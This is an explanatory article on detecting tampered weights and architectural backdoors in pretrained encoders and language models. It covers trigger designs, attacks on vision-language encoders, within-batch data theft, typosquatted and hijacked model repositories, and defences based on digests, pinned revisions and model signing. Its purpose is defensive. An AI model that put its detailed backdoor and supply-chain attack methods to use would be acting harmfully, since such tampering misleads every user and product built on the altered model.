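# Detecting tampered weights in pretrained neural networks whose architecture is unchanged

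## Feature extractors, parameters and hidden backdoors

A pretrained neural network is distributed as code that defines its calculations and a file of numbers, called weights, that the code uses. An attacker can tamper with the network by changing only the weights and leaving the code as published. The network still runs and, if the attacker was careful, still gives good answers except on inputs that carry a signal the attacker chose. To detect such tampering, an inspector can compare the weights with a trusted version or, if none exists, look for signs of interference in the weights themselves. The problem is most pressing for networks that other people build on, because one altered file can end up in many products whose makers never changed it.

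### Parameters and architecture

Take a single layer that computes y = Wx + b. The input x is a list of three numbers, W is a grid with two rows and three columns, b is a list of two numbers, and so the output y is a list of two numbers as well. Suppose the rows of W are (0.5, −1.0, 0.1) and (2.0, 0.5, 0.2), and b is (0.3, −0.5). For the input x = (1, 2, 0) the layer gives:

y₁ = 0.5·1 − 1.0·2 + 0.1·0 + 0.3 = −1.2

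y₂ = 2.0·1 + 0.5·2 + 0.2·0 − 0.5 = 2.5

The eight numbers in W and b are the layer's parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, and the file stores them in grids called tensors. The architecture is everything except these values, which here means the operations (multiply, then add) and the tensor shapes (two by three for W, length two for b). Real networks chain many such layers, with simple nonlinear functions in between, and can have billions of parameters.

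If someone changes the last entry in the top row of W from 0.1 to 6, the output for the input (1, 2, 0) stays the same, because the third input is zero. For the input (1, 2, 1), the output changes from (−1.1, 2.7) to (4.8, 2.7). If the larger output decides the answer, the edit changes the answer. If the third input is a corner pixel that is dark in nearly every photograph, someone testing with ordinary photographs is unlikely to notice. This is a parameter-only edit, which leaves the code, the shapes and the file length unchanged. An attacker can also put a backdoor into the architecture, which leaves different traces. The 6 is easy to spot among eight parameters, but a change spread thinly over many of a hundred million parameters is much harder to find.

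### What a feature extractor does

A feature extractor, or encoder, is a pretrained network that turns an input into a vector of numbers for other models to use. An image encoder might turn a picture into 512 numbers, with similar vectors for pictures with similar content. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two common ways to build a classifier on top of an image encoder. A user with some labelled pictures can run them through the encoder and train a small network on the resulting vectors. A user without labelled pictures can still build a classifier if the encoder comes with a matching text encoder, as in OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

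Encoders also let language models process images. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes this as a principal current use, with the encoder frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the rest of the system trains. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, note that the developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used vision-language models, kept their encoders frozen throughout training to avoid degrading them. Any tampering with the encoder's weights beforehand therefore carries over unchanged into the finished system, which receives each image only as the vectors those weights produce.

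*OpenVision* (2025) reports that multimodal models had until then relied "almost exclusively" on OpenAI's CLIP encoders. There are more alternatives now, but popular encoders are still worthwhile targets for attackers.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a word or a phrase. For example, Jia and colleagues trained an image encoder on small everyday photographs, made an altered copy, and built a traffic-sign classifier on each. Their trigger was a white square, 10 pixels by 10, in the bottom right corner of a picture 32 pixels wide. The attacker wanted any sign with this square to be classified as "priority sign".

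Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test pictures that a classifier gets right, was 81.84% with the original encoder and 82.27% with the altered one. The attack success rate, the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor produces its intended effect, was 98.64%. When the researchers put the same white square on pictures for the untampered classifier, it labeled only 2.79% of them "priority sign", so the square alone doesn't explain the attack's success. This baseline is worth checking every time because it can be much higher. On a task with photographs of house numbers, it was 37.53% because the attacker's target digit was also the most common one in the data.

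A buyer who tested both traffic-sign classifiers on ordinary pictures would, if anything, have preferred the one with the backdoor. Backdoored models typically pass such tests. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs, which ordinary performance monitoring usually catches, from backdoor poisoning, which affects only a small set of targeted inputs. NIST is describing attacks during training, but the distinction applies equally to edits made to a finished model file.

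Damage to an encoder can spread to the models built on it. Jia and colleagues used a single altered encoder to attack three classifiers at once, each with its own trigger, without access to the classifiers' data or training. The attack succeeded 93.35% of the time on traffic signs and 100% of the time on both house numbers and everyday objects. Liu and Zhang attacked vision-language models in a similar way. They altered the encoder so that adding a pattern invisible to people made any picture yield nearly the same features as a picture the attacker had chosen. Models built on that encoder then gave fluent descriptions of the wrong scene, with a reported attack success rate above 99%.

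Both attacks continued training the clean encoder with a purpose-built objective, but training isn't strictly necessary. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the parameters of trained image classifiers directly, without changing the architecture. Their backdoors had success rates of at least 96% while reducing accuracy by at most about three percentage points. These figures don't transfer directly to encoders, but an encoder has the same kinds of layers, and its file format wouldn't stop someone from editing it by hand.

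### Where tampering can enter

Between the first training run and the moment a user loads the file, quite a few people have a chance to alter the weights.

A developer can deliberately release a backdoored model under its own name. It can also do so unknowingly, because the training data comes from the open web. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million image-text pairs. For one type of encoder, poisoning only 0.01% of the pairs, a couple of hundred pictures, was enough to reach an attack success rate of 100%.

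Insiders already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, mentions a ByteDance intern who reportedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Details of that case are scarce, and most of the other insider cases in the report are thefts.

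A re-uploader takes a published model, alters it and puts it back online, perhaps under a name that differs by a letter. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration that relied on such a lookalike name.

People who run language models on their own computers mostly download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this version is usually made by someone other than the developer. The 198 popular repositories in their survey came from 61 publishers. The developer's signature, if there is one, covers only the original file, so it can't be used to verify the quantized one. The same problem arises when an outsider converts an image encoder.

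Finally, attackers can tamper with weights during storage or delivery. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how a compromised mirror, registry or local cache can serve an altered file while the original repository stays clean. The paper studies the program code that ships with models, but weight files travel through the same channels, so the same attack applies to them.

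An inspector's options depend on what is available to compare with the suspect file. The most useful references are a trusted copy of the published version and a digest, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes.

| Who altered the weights | What the inspector may hold |
|---|---|
| Developer, or an insider before release | Often only the suspect file, since the official digest matches the altered weights; a trusted base model if the developer started from someone else's |
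| Insider after release | The official digest, if the insider could not rewrite it too, and perhaps an earlier trusted copy |
| Re-uploader claiming an exact copy | The original's digest and a trusted copy |
| Re-uploader offering a fine-tuned version | A trusted copy of the base model, but no digest for the result |
| Converter | A digest and a trusted copy of the source, but usually no independent digest for the converted file |
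| Storage service or mirror | The developer's digest, and a trusted copy from the original repository |

The poorest position is to have the suspect file and nothing else, and it isn't rare. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) starts from the assumption that a user has a possibly compromised encoder and the pictures to feed it, with no other data, because the original training data for a third party's encoder is usually out of reach. (The method it proposes runs the encoder and watches its output, so it is not weight inspection.)

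Most publicly known cases of weight tampering are demonstrations by researchers. Reese and colleagues report finding no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when they tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories. This is mildly reassuring, but only to the extent that the detectors are reliable.

### Two different questions

An inspector may want to know whether a file is the published model, or whether the model is free of backdoors. People tend to confuse these two questions, which require different evidence.

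An inspector who has a trustworthy digest of the published model can check whether a download matches that model byte for byte by computing the download's digest and comparing the two. This check is exact and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

An inspector checking whether a model is clean has no such reference to compare it with. Nobody can try every possible trigger, and a flawed model can look like a sabotaged one. Reese and colleagues, whose programme built 19,264 models and put trojans into roughly half of them, found it hard to tell a trojan from bad training when a network kept getting one category wrong, and false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. The inspector therefore gets a score and has to judge it against the scores of other models. Even then, the score may be uninformative. Jia and colleagues trained a detector on the outputs of 200 clean and 200 backdoored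 encoders, then tested it on six new ones. Its average accuracy was 0.52, which is about chance. Six encoders make a very small test, but the result gives no reason to trust the detector.

A downloaded model can match the official release exactly and still respond to a hidden trigger. While searching a public collection of captioned images, Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They suspected that models trained on such data had learned the cake as an accidental trigger. To check, they reconstructed a trigger pattern from a model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP, pasted it onto standard test photographs, and recorded an attack success rate of 98.92%. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this trigger. The word "backdoor" is debatable here, because it's also possible to find patterns that fool an ordinary network,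 and the researchers counted the cakes in a smaller, related dataset, not the one behind the OpenCLIP model. Either way, a user whose copy matched the official digest would have had the vulnerable model.

A the digest mismatch does not prove that a model has been tampered with. If a laboratory trains a published encoder a little further on its own microscope images, most of the stored numbers shift slightly and the digest changes completely, without any tampering. Jia and colleagues also made their backdoored encoder by further training, so a digest check would fail in the same way for both. *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, describes a published image model whose file matched neither of the two digests that its author had listed over time. The paper's most likely explanation is that the author updated the model and forgot to update the digest.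 Conversion can also cause a mismatch. Liu and Tsai show that two untampered conversions of the same language model can differ in their bytes because of a single compiler setting.

Only the first question has an exact answer, so most research on the second reports how well a detector separates clean models from tampered ones in a collection. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

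The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector flags. It depends on the alarm threshold the inspector sets, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate.

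## How parameter edits differ from backdoors built into the architecture

An attacker can put the same backdoor in two different places. In the small layer y = Wx + b from the previous section, changing one weight from 0.1 to 6 raised the first output whenever the third input was active. Someone could leave all eight weights alone and get the same effect by adding a line to the code:

y₁ ← y₁ + 5.9·x₃

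The weight-edited and code-edited versions give the same output for every input, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. The weight edit changes one number in the weight file and leaves the published code as it was, while the code edit adds an operation to the model and leaves the weight file unchanged.

### What a reader of the code can see

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues built twelve kinds of architectural backdoor for image classifiers, and the median one needed only nine extra lines of code. Each has a detector, made of ordinary operations with no learned parameters, and a step that changes the model's calculation when the detector finds the trigger.

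A backdoor built into the architecture leaves no trace in the weights. Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random seed, and the finished weights were identical bit for bit. They also loaded the weights of an ordinary classifier with 92.96% accuracy into backdoored code. With a precise trigger detector, accuracy stayed within 0.05 percentage points of the original. An inspector who checked only the digest of the weight file would have approved these models, so the digest has to cover the code as well.

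Some common tools would also miss the backdoor. Printing a model in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, lists its registered layers but not operations written directly into the calculation. The drawing tool torchviz shows only components that have parameters. Finding the backdoor requires reading the source code of the calculation or a full graph of the operators the model runs, but neither would reveal an edit that changes only parameters.

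### What survives further training

Architectural backdoors drew attention because they can remain even after the weights are replaced. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built one by adding a connection from the input image to a late layer of a small image classifier. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in a corner of the image. They compared it with two backdoors in the weights, one trained in with poisoned data, as in BadNets, and one edited in by hand using Hong and colleagues' method.

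The architectural backdoor, the poisoned data and the hand edit all worked on the model as delivered. On a standard task with ten classes, the trigger cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0% (chance level) with the architectural backdoor, from 81.2% to 10.1% with the poisoned data, and from 77.0% to 19.6% with the hand edit.

The researchers then took models for German traffic signs and trained them further on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, the poisoned one faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. They also retrained the models from random weights to recognise celebrities' faces. This removed both weight backdoors, but with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy about eightfold, to chance level. In the paper's examples, the model identified every triggered face as Will Smith.

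In the small layer, retraining from scratch replaces the 6 in W with a new number but leaves the line that adds 5.9·x₃. Training could cancel that line by learning a weight of about −5.8 in the same position, but not if the third input is zero in every training example, because each correction to that weight is proportional to the third input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw that real networks could likewise learn to counteract a detector that often fired by accident during training, so a lasting backdoor needs a detector that does not fire on ordinary data.

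By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a weight edit. If the third input stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, the 6 doesn't change unless the training procedure automatically shrinks all weights. Most weights in a real network respond to many inputs and do change, which fits the fading in the traffic-sign experiment. But *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of the field, cites an early traffic-sign backdoor that persisted after fine-tuning on a new task.

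Persistence matters less for feature extractors than these experiments might suggest, because many users keep the encoder frozen. Retraining from scratch would remove a backdoor from the weights, but people download encoders to avoid training their own. The more important difference is that replacing suspect code with official code easily removes a backdoor in that code but leaves edited weights unchanged.

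| | Parameter-only edit | Architectural backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour is stored | Values in the weight file | Code, configuration or operator graph |
| What a reader of the code can see | Nothing unusual | Extra operations, if the reader recognises them |
| Digest of the weight file alone | Changes | Can stay the same |
| Fine-tuning | May weaken or remove it | Can leave it fully working |
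| Retraining from scratch on clean data | Removes it | Can leave it fully working |
| Running the weights in official code | Leaves it in place | Removes it |

### Later designs and leaks between users

The 2022 design made the model fail, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. The design also needed a path from input to output that bypassed the learned layers, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture with such a path. This rule is no longer enough, because one of the backdoors built by Langford and colleagues read only the network's output values. Their work also let an attacker pick any trigger and force a chosen answer.

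One recommendation for finding architectural backdoors is to concentrate on the few places where the code handles raw inputs, outputs or frozen embeddings, because an attacker who doesn't know the final weights can't make the network recognise a trigger anywhere else. This shortcut saves little work with a published encoder, because the attacker knows all the weights and can make any layer recognise a trigger.

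Childress and colleagues describe several other ways to plant an architectural backdoor. A compromised compiler or export tool can add a branch after the developer's code has passed review, so the branch appears in the exported graph but not in the source code. An attacker can also tamper with software that designs architectures automatically. The survey reports that a scanner from the security company Protect AI raised about 352,000 issues of all kinds across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main public model repository. Some were suspected architectural backdoors, but the researchers treat these as unconfirmed because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the suspicious branches.

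The survey also describes a kind of damage that weight edits usually can't do. Servers often process requests from several users together, as a batch with one row per user. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) showed that a handful of extra operators can copy data between rows. An attacker whose request contains the trigger then receives or replaces another user's answer. By shifting the model's internal values, the researchers could also make language models repeat the victim's question. This worked in at least 88% of tests on each of three models, once they had picked the best layer.

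If an architecture processes each row of a batch separately, no choice of weights can leak data between rows, because no operation connects them. Some mixture-of-experts models, which route different inputs to different parts of the network, already mix rows slightly. Küchler and colleagues attacked language models but expect the method to work on vision models too. An encoder that processes images in batches gives an attacker the same opportunity.

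They also wrote a program that follows each user's data through the operator graph and tries to prove that no user's row affects another's. They ran it on 1,680 files in ONNX, an exchange format that stores operators and weights together. It cleared 361 files and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 fell into neither group; the analysis needs fixed tensor sizes and a rule for every operator. Each proof covers only the input size tested.

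The leaks were apparently accidental. They came from a standard operator that quantizes values while the model runs, using one minimum and one maximum for the whole batch. Model conversion had changed the architecture in a way that affected privacy, probably without anyone noticing.

### Are changed architectures easy to spot?

The TrojAI programme left architectural backdoors out of its work. Reese and colleagues explain that well-known published architectures are prevalent, that any deviation from them would require justification, and that checking the network definition on receipt is relatively straightforward. (Childress and colleagues state that TrojAI's fifteenth round tested structural backdoors, which doesn't fit the programme's own account.)

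The argument is sound if the inspector has an official implementation for comparison, but often there isn't one. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that official models from Microsoft, Salesforce and others require users to enable `trust_remote_code`, which lets the library run code supplied with the model. If the model is new, that code may be the only implementation, so the inspector would have nothing to compare it with.

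Even familiar architectures come in several versions. Langford and colleagues note that the ResNet18 image classifier in PyTorch's official collection differs from both the original paper's description and a popular community version. An architectural deviation found during inspection may therefore be a legitimate variant rather than a backdoor.

Without a reference, someone has to read the code and judge it, and people are bad at this. Langford and colleagues gave 11 participants two minutes per file and told them backdoors might be present. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of reviews of backdoored files and suspected something in 40% of reviews of clean ones.

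Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, without saying which was which. Before any warning, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of one model, and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

Both studies were small and gave participants little time, but those in the second study had an easier job than a real inspector because they saw only the relevant files. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file, so a program that compared the file line by line with a known clean copy would have shown where it was. Reese and colleagues are therefore right about comparing code, but these studies don't support the same confidence in reading it.

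Large exported graphs are harder to compare than source code because export tools merge, split and rename operators, so two untampered exports of the same model can look different. Reading the graphs is no easier. Langford and colleagues show that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor but is harmless. Childress and colleagues recommend automatic graph comparison as a quick way to find obvious additions, but warn that it can miss logic spread over many operators.

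### The architecture check, step by step

It is best to avoid having to judge the suspect's code at all. An inspector can do this in the following order.

1. **Obtain the model code independently.** Take it from the developer's official repository or library release, at the revision that belongs to the published version. Don't take it from whoever supplied the suspect file.
2. **Load only the tensors into that code.** Use a format that holds tensors and no executable code, such as safetensors, and leave the option for running supplied code switched off. Set the loader to stop at any missing or unexpected tensor, since a lenient loader may skip an extra one with no more than a warning.
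3. **Compare tensor names, shapes and number types** with those of the published version. Include buffers, which are tensors that the file stores but that training doesn't adjust in the usual way.
4. **Compare the configuration**, the small text file that sets such things as the number of layers and the activation function.
5. **Compare the operator graph if the format carries one.** Export a trusted copy with the same tool, version and settings, then compare operators, connections and constants. Langford and colleagues advise using the graph as it stands after all optimisation, because an earlier one may not be what the machine runs.

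An inspector who runs the suspect model's tensors in the official code avoids any backdoor in the supplied code, even an undetected one, because the supplied code never runs. ONNX files need more care because the file itself defines the calculation, so the user must either rely on the graph comparison or move the tensors into official code.

### Borderline cases

Some things that ship with a model are harder to classify than W and b.

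Batch normalisation, a common step in convolutional image encoders, rescales each channel x as

γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

In batch normalization, γ and β are learned during training, while μ and σ² are running estimates of the channel's mean and variance. The weight file stores all four as tensors, so changing any of them is a parameter-only edit. With γ = 1, β = 0 and σ² = 1, moving μ from 0 to −3 raises every value in the channel by about 3. A tool that lists only trainable parameters would miss this change because it omits μ and σ². The constant ε is normally set in the code or configuration, so changing it is an architectural change.

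Changing the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers, is an architectural change, even if it changes only one word in the configuration. For example, OpenAI's CLIP encoders use a fast approximation of the GELU function. For an input of 1, the approximation gives 0.846 and the exact function gives 0.841. Such differences can add up over many layers, but swapping one function for the other leaves the weight file unchanged.

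A scaling constant can be either a parameter or part of the architecture. CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by a learned factor stored in the weight file, so changing this factor is a parameter edit. A factor written into the code belongs to the architecture. In an exported graph, constants from the code can be stored beside the weights, so the inspector should compare both. Looking for odd numbers isn't enough, because harmless code can contain them too. The second most common false suspicion in Langford and colleagues' study was harmless code that rescales the input colours with hard-coded values such as 0.229.

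Preprocessing files are outside the network, so inspectors need to compare them separately. An untampered encoder with the wrong preprocessing setting will produce the wrong vectors. For example, one common setting subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and divides by 0.5, which turns 0.8 into 0.6. Another subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, which turns 0.8 into about 1.38. A tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that a text encoder reads, can cause the same problem. If someone swaps two entries in its vocabulary, the encoder receives the wrong word even though its weights and architecture match the original.

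An extra tensor suggests that the file was meant for different code. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor kept the numbers it needed in a buffer, which was included in the weight file but not in lists of trainable parameters. Such a tensor has no effect in official code, but its presence is a good reason to ask where the file came from. An extra tensor can also have an innocent explanation, since some older model files contain a list of position numbers that newer library versions no longer save.

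An adapter changes from an architectural addition to a parameter edit when it is merged into the model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra matrices that modifies a model without retraining all of it. In the common LoRA design, the model uses W + BA instead of W, where B and A are thin matrices. For the small layer, B could be the column (1, 0) and A the row (0, 0, 5.9), so BA has 5.9 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the adapter ships separately, the base file is untouched and the addition is visible as new tensors and a new operation. If someone merges it, the top right entry of W becomes 0.1 + 5.9 = 6, exactly the edit from the beginning. The merged file has the original shapes and needs no unusual code, so only its values have changed.

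Papers don't always agree on which attacks count as architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues' discussion of architectural backdoors includes an attack by Qi and colleagues that overwrites a few filters in a trained image classifier so that they act as a tiny separate network. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. It changes stored values but not operations or shapes, so for an inspector it is a parameter-only edit.

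### What a passed check leaves open

Every parameter-only edit passes all five steps. The layer with the 6 in it passes because it has the official code and two tensors with the right names, shapes and types. The backdoored image encoders of Jia and colleagues would also pass, because further training changed only their parameter values. The check can't show that the weights are the published ones, since a file of random numbers with the right shapes would pass too.

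A backdoor in the developer's own code would also pass inspection, since the inspector would be comparing the code with itself. Küchler and colleagues consider this less likely at leading laboratories, where coworkers review code, and think the main risk is third parties who convert and redistribute models. A compromised compiler can also add a branch after the inspection, so the check should cover the compiled model where possible, or the user should compile the inspected files with tools from a trusted source.

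## Checking a download against the published version with hashes and signatures

After checking the architecture, the inspector still has to find out whether the numbers are the developer's. If the developer has published digests or a signature, this takes six steps:

1. Find the developer's official repository, starting from the developer's own website or paper.
2. Write down the exact revision.
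3. Get the expected digest of every file through a channel that the supplier of the download doesn't control.
4. Compute the digest of every downloaded file, including the configuration, the tokenizer or image preprocessing settings, and any code.
5. Compare the two lists, counting a missing or extra file as a mismatch.
6. Verify the signature, if there is one, and check who signed.

Only bytes matter here, so the procedure is the same for an image encoder and a language model.

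### Finding the right repository

A download can match the digests in its repository and still be a fake, because anyone can open a repository under an unused name. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. The company used a technique called rank-one editing to make the model give a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. A copy downloaded from that repository would have matched the digests there.

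In May 2026, a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached Hugging Face's trending list by imitating openai/privacy-filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostors copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word and added a file, loader.py, that downloaded and ran information-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

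Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the fake repository in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Download counts are therefore poor evidence that a repository is official. The harm came from a code file, so an inspector who hashed only the weights could have missed it.

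Even a correctly spelled account name may no longer belong to its original owner. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register a Hugging Face account name after its owner deletes the account. If the owner had first transferred a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one without users noticing. Once a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and the same request downloads the stranger's files.

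Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names open to this kind of takeover. The researchers also registered abandoned names whose models were still available on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They uploaded models containing code that opened a remote connection, and gained access to the machines that ran them on each platform. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared. These demonstrations also used code, but a takeover could deliver edited weights just as easily.

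### Pinning the revision

Model repositories on Hugging Face change over time, and programs request the latest version by default. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, this request downloads a file again if it has changed since the last download. An inspector who checked the model in March may therefore be running different weights in April.

To prevent this, Unit 42 recommends naming a specific commit in the `revision` setting when loading a model. A commit identifier is a 40-character digest that the version-control program git computes from the repository's contents and history, so new contents always get a new identifier. A tag such as "v1.0" is less reliable because the repository's owner can delete it and recreate it on a different commit.

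Pinning would also stop most name takeovers. The newcomer's repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails. If the newcomer has copied the original history, the request returns the original files.

A pinned commit doesn't replace file digests. Git normally computes its identifiers with SHA-1, and researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Pinning also only keeps the version from changing, so someone who pins a commit made after the tampering will get the tampered weights every time.

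### What a SHA-256 digest guarantees

SHA-256, the usual hash function for files, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but the digest of the first begins with 2cf24dba and that of the second with 185f8db3.

Nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. The best known way to make an altered file match a particular published digest is essentially trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the expected digest is right, a match therefore shows that the file is the published one. Making the edit tiny or spreading it over many weights doesn't help an attacker pass this check, though it can help against methods that look for suspicious patterns in the weights.

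The guarantee holds only for the full digest. The file names of PyTorch's official image classifiers end in the first eight characters of the digest, such as f37072fd. Eight characters are 32 bits, so an attacker would need about four billion attempts to produce an altered file that matches them, which is feasible on one computer. A digest this short is enough to detect a damaged download but not deliberate tampering.

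### Where to get the expected digest

Many download pages show a digest next to the file. Someone who has taken over the account or server can usually replace both, so the tampered file will match the digest shown.

Hugging Face's own tool, `hf cache verify`, has this limitation. According to the *Hub Python Library documentation*, it recomputes the checksums of local files and compares them with those on the Hub, for any revision the user chooses. By default it only warns about missing or extra files, so an inspector should add the two options that turn these warnings into errors. The independent tool hf_fetch_model, whose source code is on docs.rs, makes a similar comparison using the SHA-256 digests that the Hub records for large files.

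Both tools can detect an incomplete download, a modified local copy or a mirror that serves altered files. They can't detect altered weights that someone uploaded through the developer's account, because the Hub's record would match the altered file.

A better source for the expected digest is one that an attacker would have to compromise separately. In OpenAI's original CLIP release, for example, the code on GitHub contains the expected SHA-256 digest of each weight file, while the weights are on a different server. The loading function computes the digest after downloading and stops if it doesn't match. An attacker with access to only the weight server could not get an altered image encoder past this check.

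A reference digest can also come from the developer's paper or from a record that a colleague made a year ago. An inspector with none of these can still record the digests at the first download. Checking against them later will reveal changes made since then, but not earlier tampering.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A digital signature reduces what the inspector needs from an independent source. The developer's public key, or the identity under which the developer signs, can be used to check many releases, whereas a list of digests covers only one.

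The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files as a single unit.

The signing tool computes a digest for each file, lists every file's path and digest in a manifest, and signs the manifest rather than each file separately. One reason, given in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), is that if every file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), listing a digest for each file also lets a computer hash the files in parallel and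 lets a user who needs only some of them check just those.

The result is a detached signature, a separate file usually named model.sig. It has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, in a standard format for statements about software. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the manifest and the signature. The outermost layer adds what a verifier needs, such as a public key or certificate. Signing doesn't change the model files, so the method works with any file format.

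To verify a model, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. Every file has to match. In Red Hat's demonstration, a signed copy of IBM's Granite language model passed verification, then failed after config.json was deleted, even though the weights were unchanged.

#### Signing with a key

In the traditional method, the developer signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key, often inside a certificate that names its owner. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that can be verified with the public key.

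The inspector needs the right public key to check a signature, and obtaining it can bring back the problem with displayed digests. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can protect themselves by keeping the certificate from an earlier download or by confirming it through another channel.

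Private keys can also leak, and a thief can then sign anything in the developer's name until people stop trusting the key.

#### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. An automated training system can sign in the same way under its own identity.

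Sigstore records each signing in a public transparency log called Rekor, where entries can be added but not changed. The entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so users can verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

To verify a signature, the inspector enters the identity that should have signed the files and the service that authenticates that identity. Both must come from the developer. If the inspector copies them from a fake repository's instructions, a successful check shows only that whoever wrote the instructions also signed the files.

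The log can't stop a rogue employee or someone with a stolen account from signing an altered model, but it makes the signing public. PyPI's *Model Signing* page, which documents the signing tool, therefore advises developers to watch the log for entries under their own identity. If nobody watches, the log is useful only for investigating afterwards.

### One changed weight in a four-file model

Suppose that a developer publishes the small layer y = Wx + b from the first section as four files, and an attacker changes the top right entry of W from 0.1 to 6. As 32-bit numbers in hexadecimal notation, these are 3DCCCCCD and 40C00000, so four bytes of the file change. The inspector's comparison might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters for readability:

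| File | Expected digest | Digest of the download |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e90ab | d2045f3e |
| config.json | 51b8e6c4 | 51b8e6c4 |
| tokenizer.json | e90d3a72 | e90d3a72 |
| modeling.py | 0fa4c815 | 0fa4c815 |

The mismatch shows which file changed, but not which weight, how much it changed or why. An attacker who expects such a check can try to cover up the edit, which requires control over more and more of the release:

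| What the attacker does | Digest shown beside the download | Digest from an independent source | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest | Signer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weight | Mismatch | Mismatch | Valid | Mismatch | As expected |
| Also replaces the displayed digest | Match | Mismatch | Valid | Mismatch | As expected |
| Also puts the new digest in the manifest | Match | Mismatch | Invalid | Match | Not established |
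| Also signs the new manifest under another identity | Match | Mismatch | Valid | Match | Wrong |
| Changes the weight before the developer computes the digests and signs | Match | Match | Valid | Match | As expected |

A tool that reported only "valid signature" would accept the altered model in the fourth row, so the inspector has to specify the expected signer.

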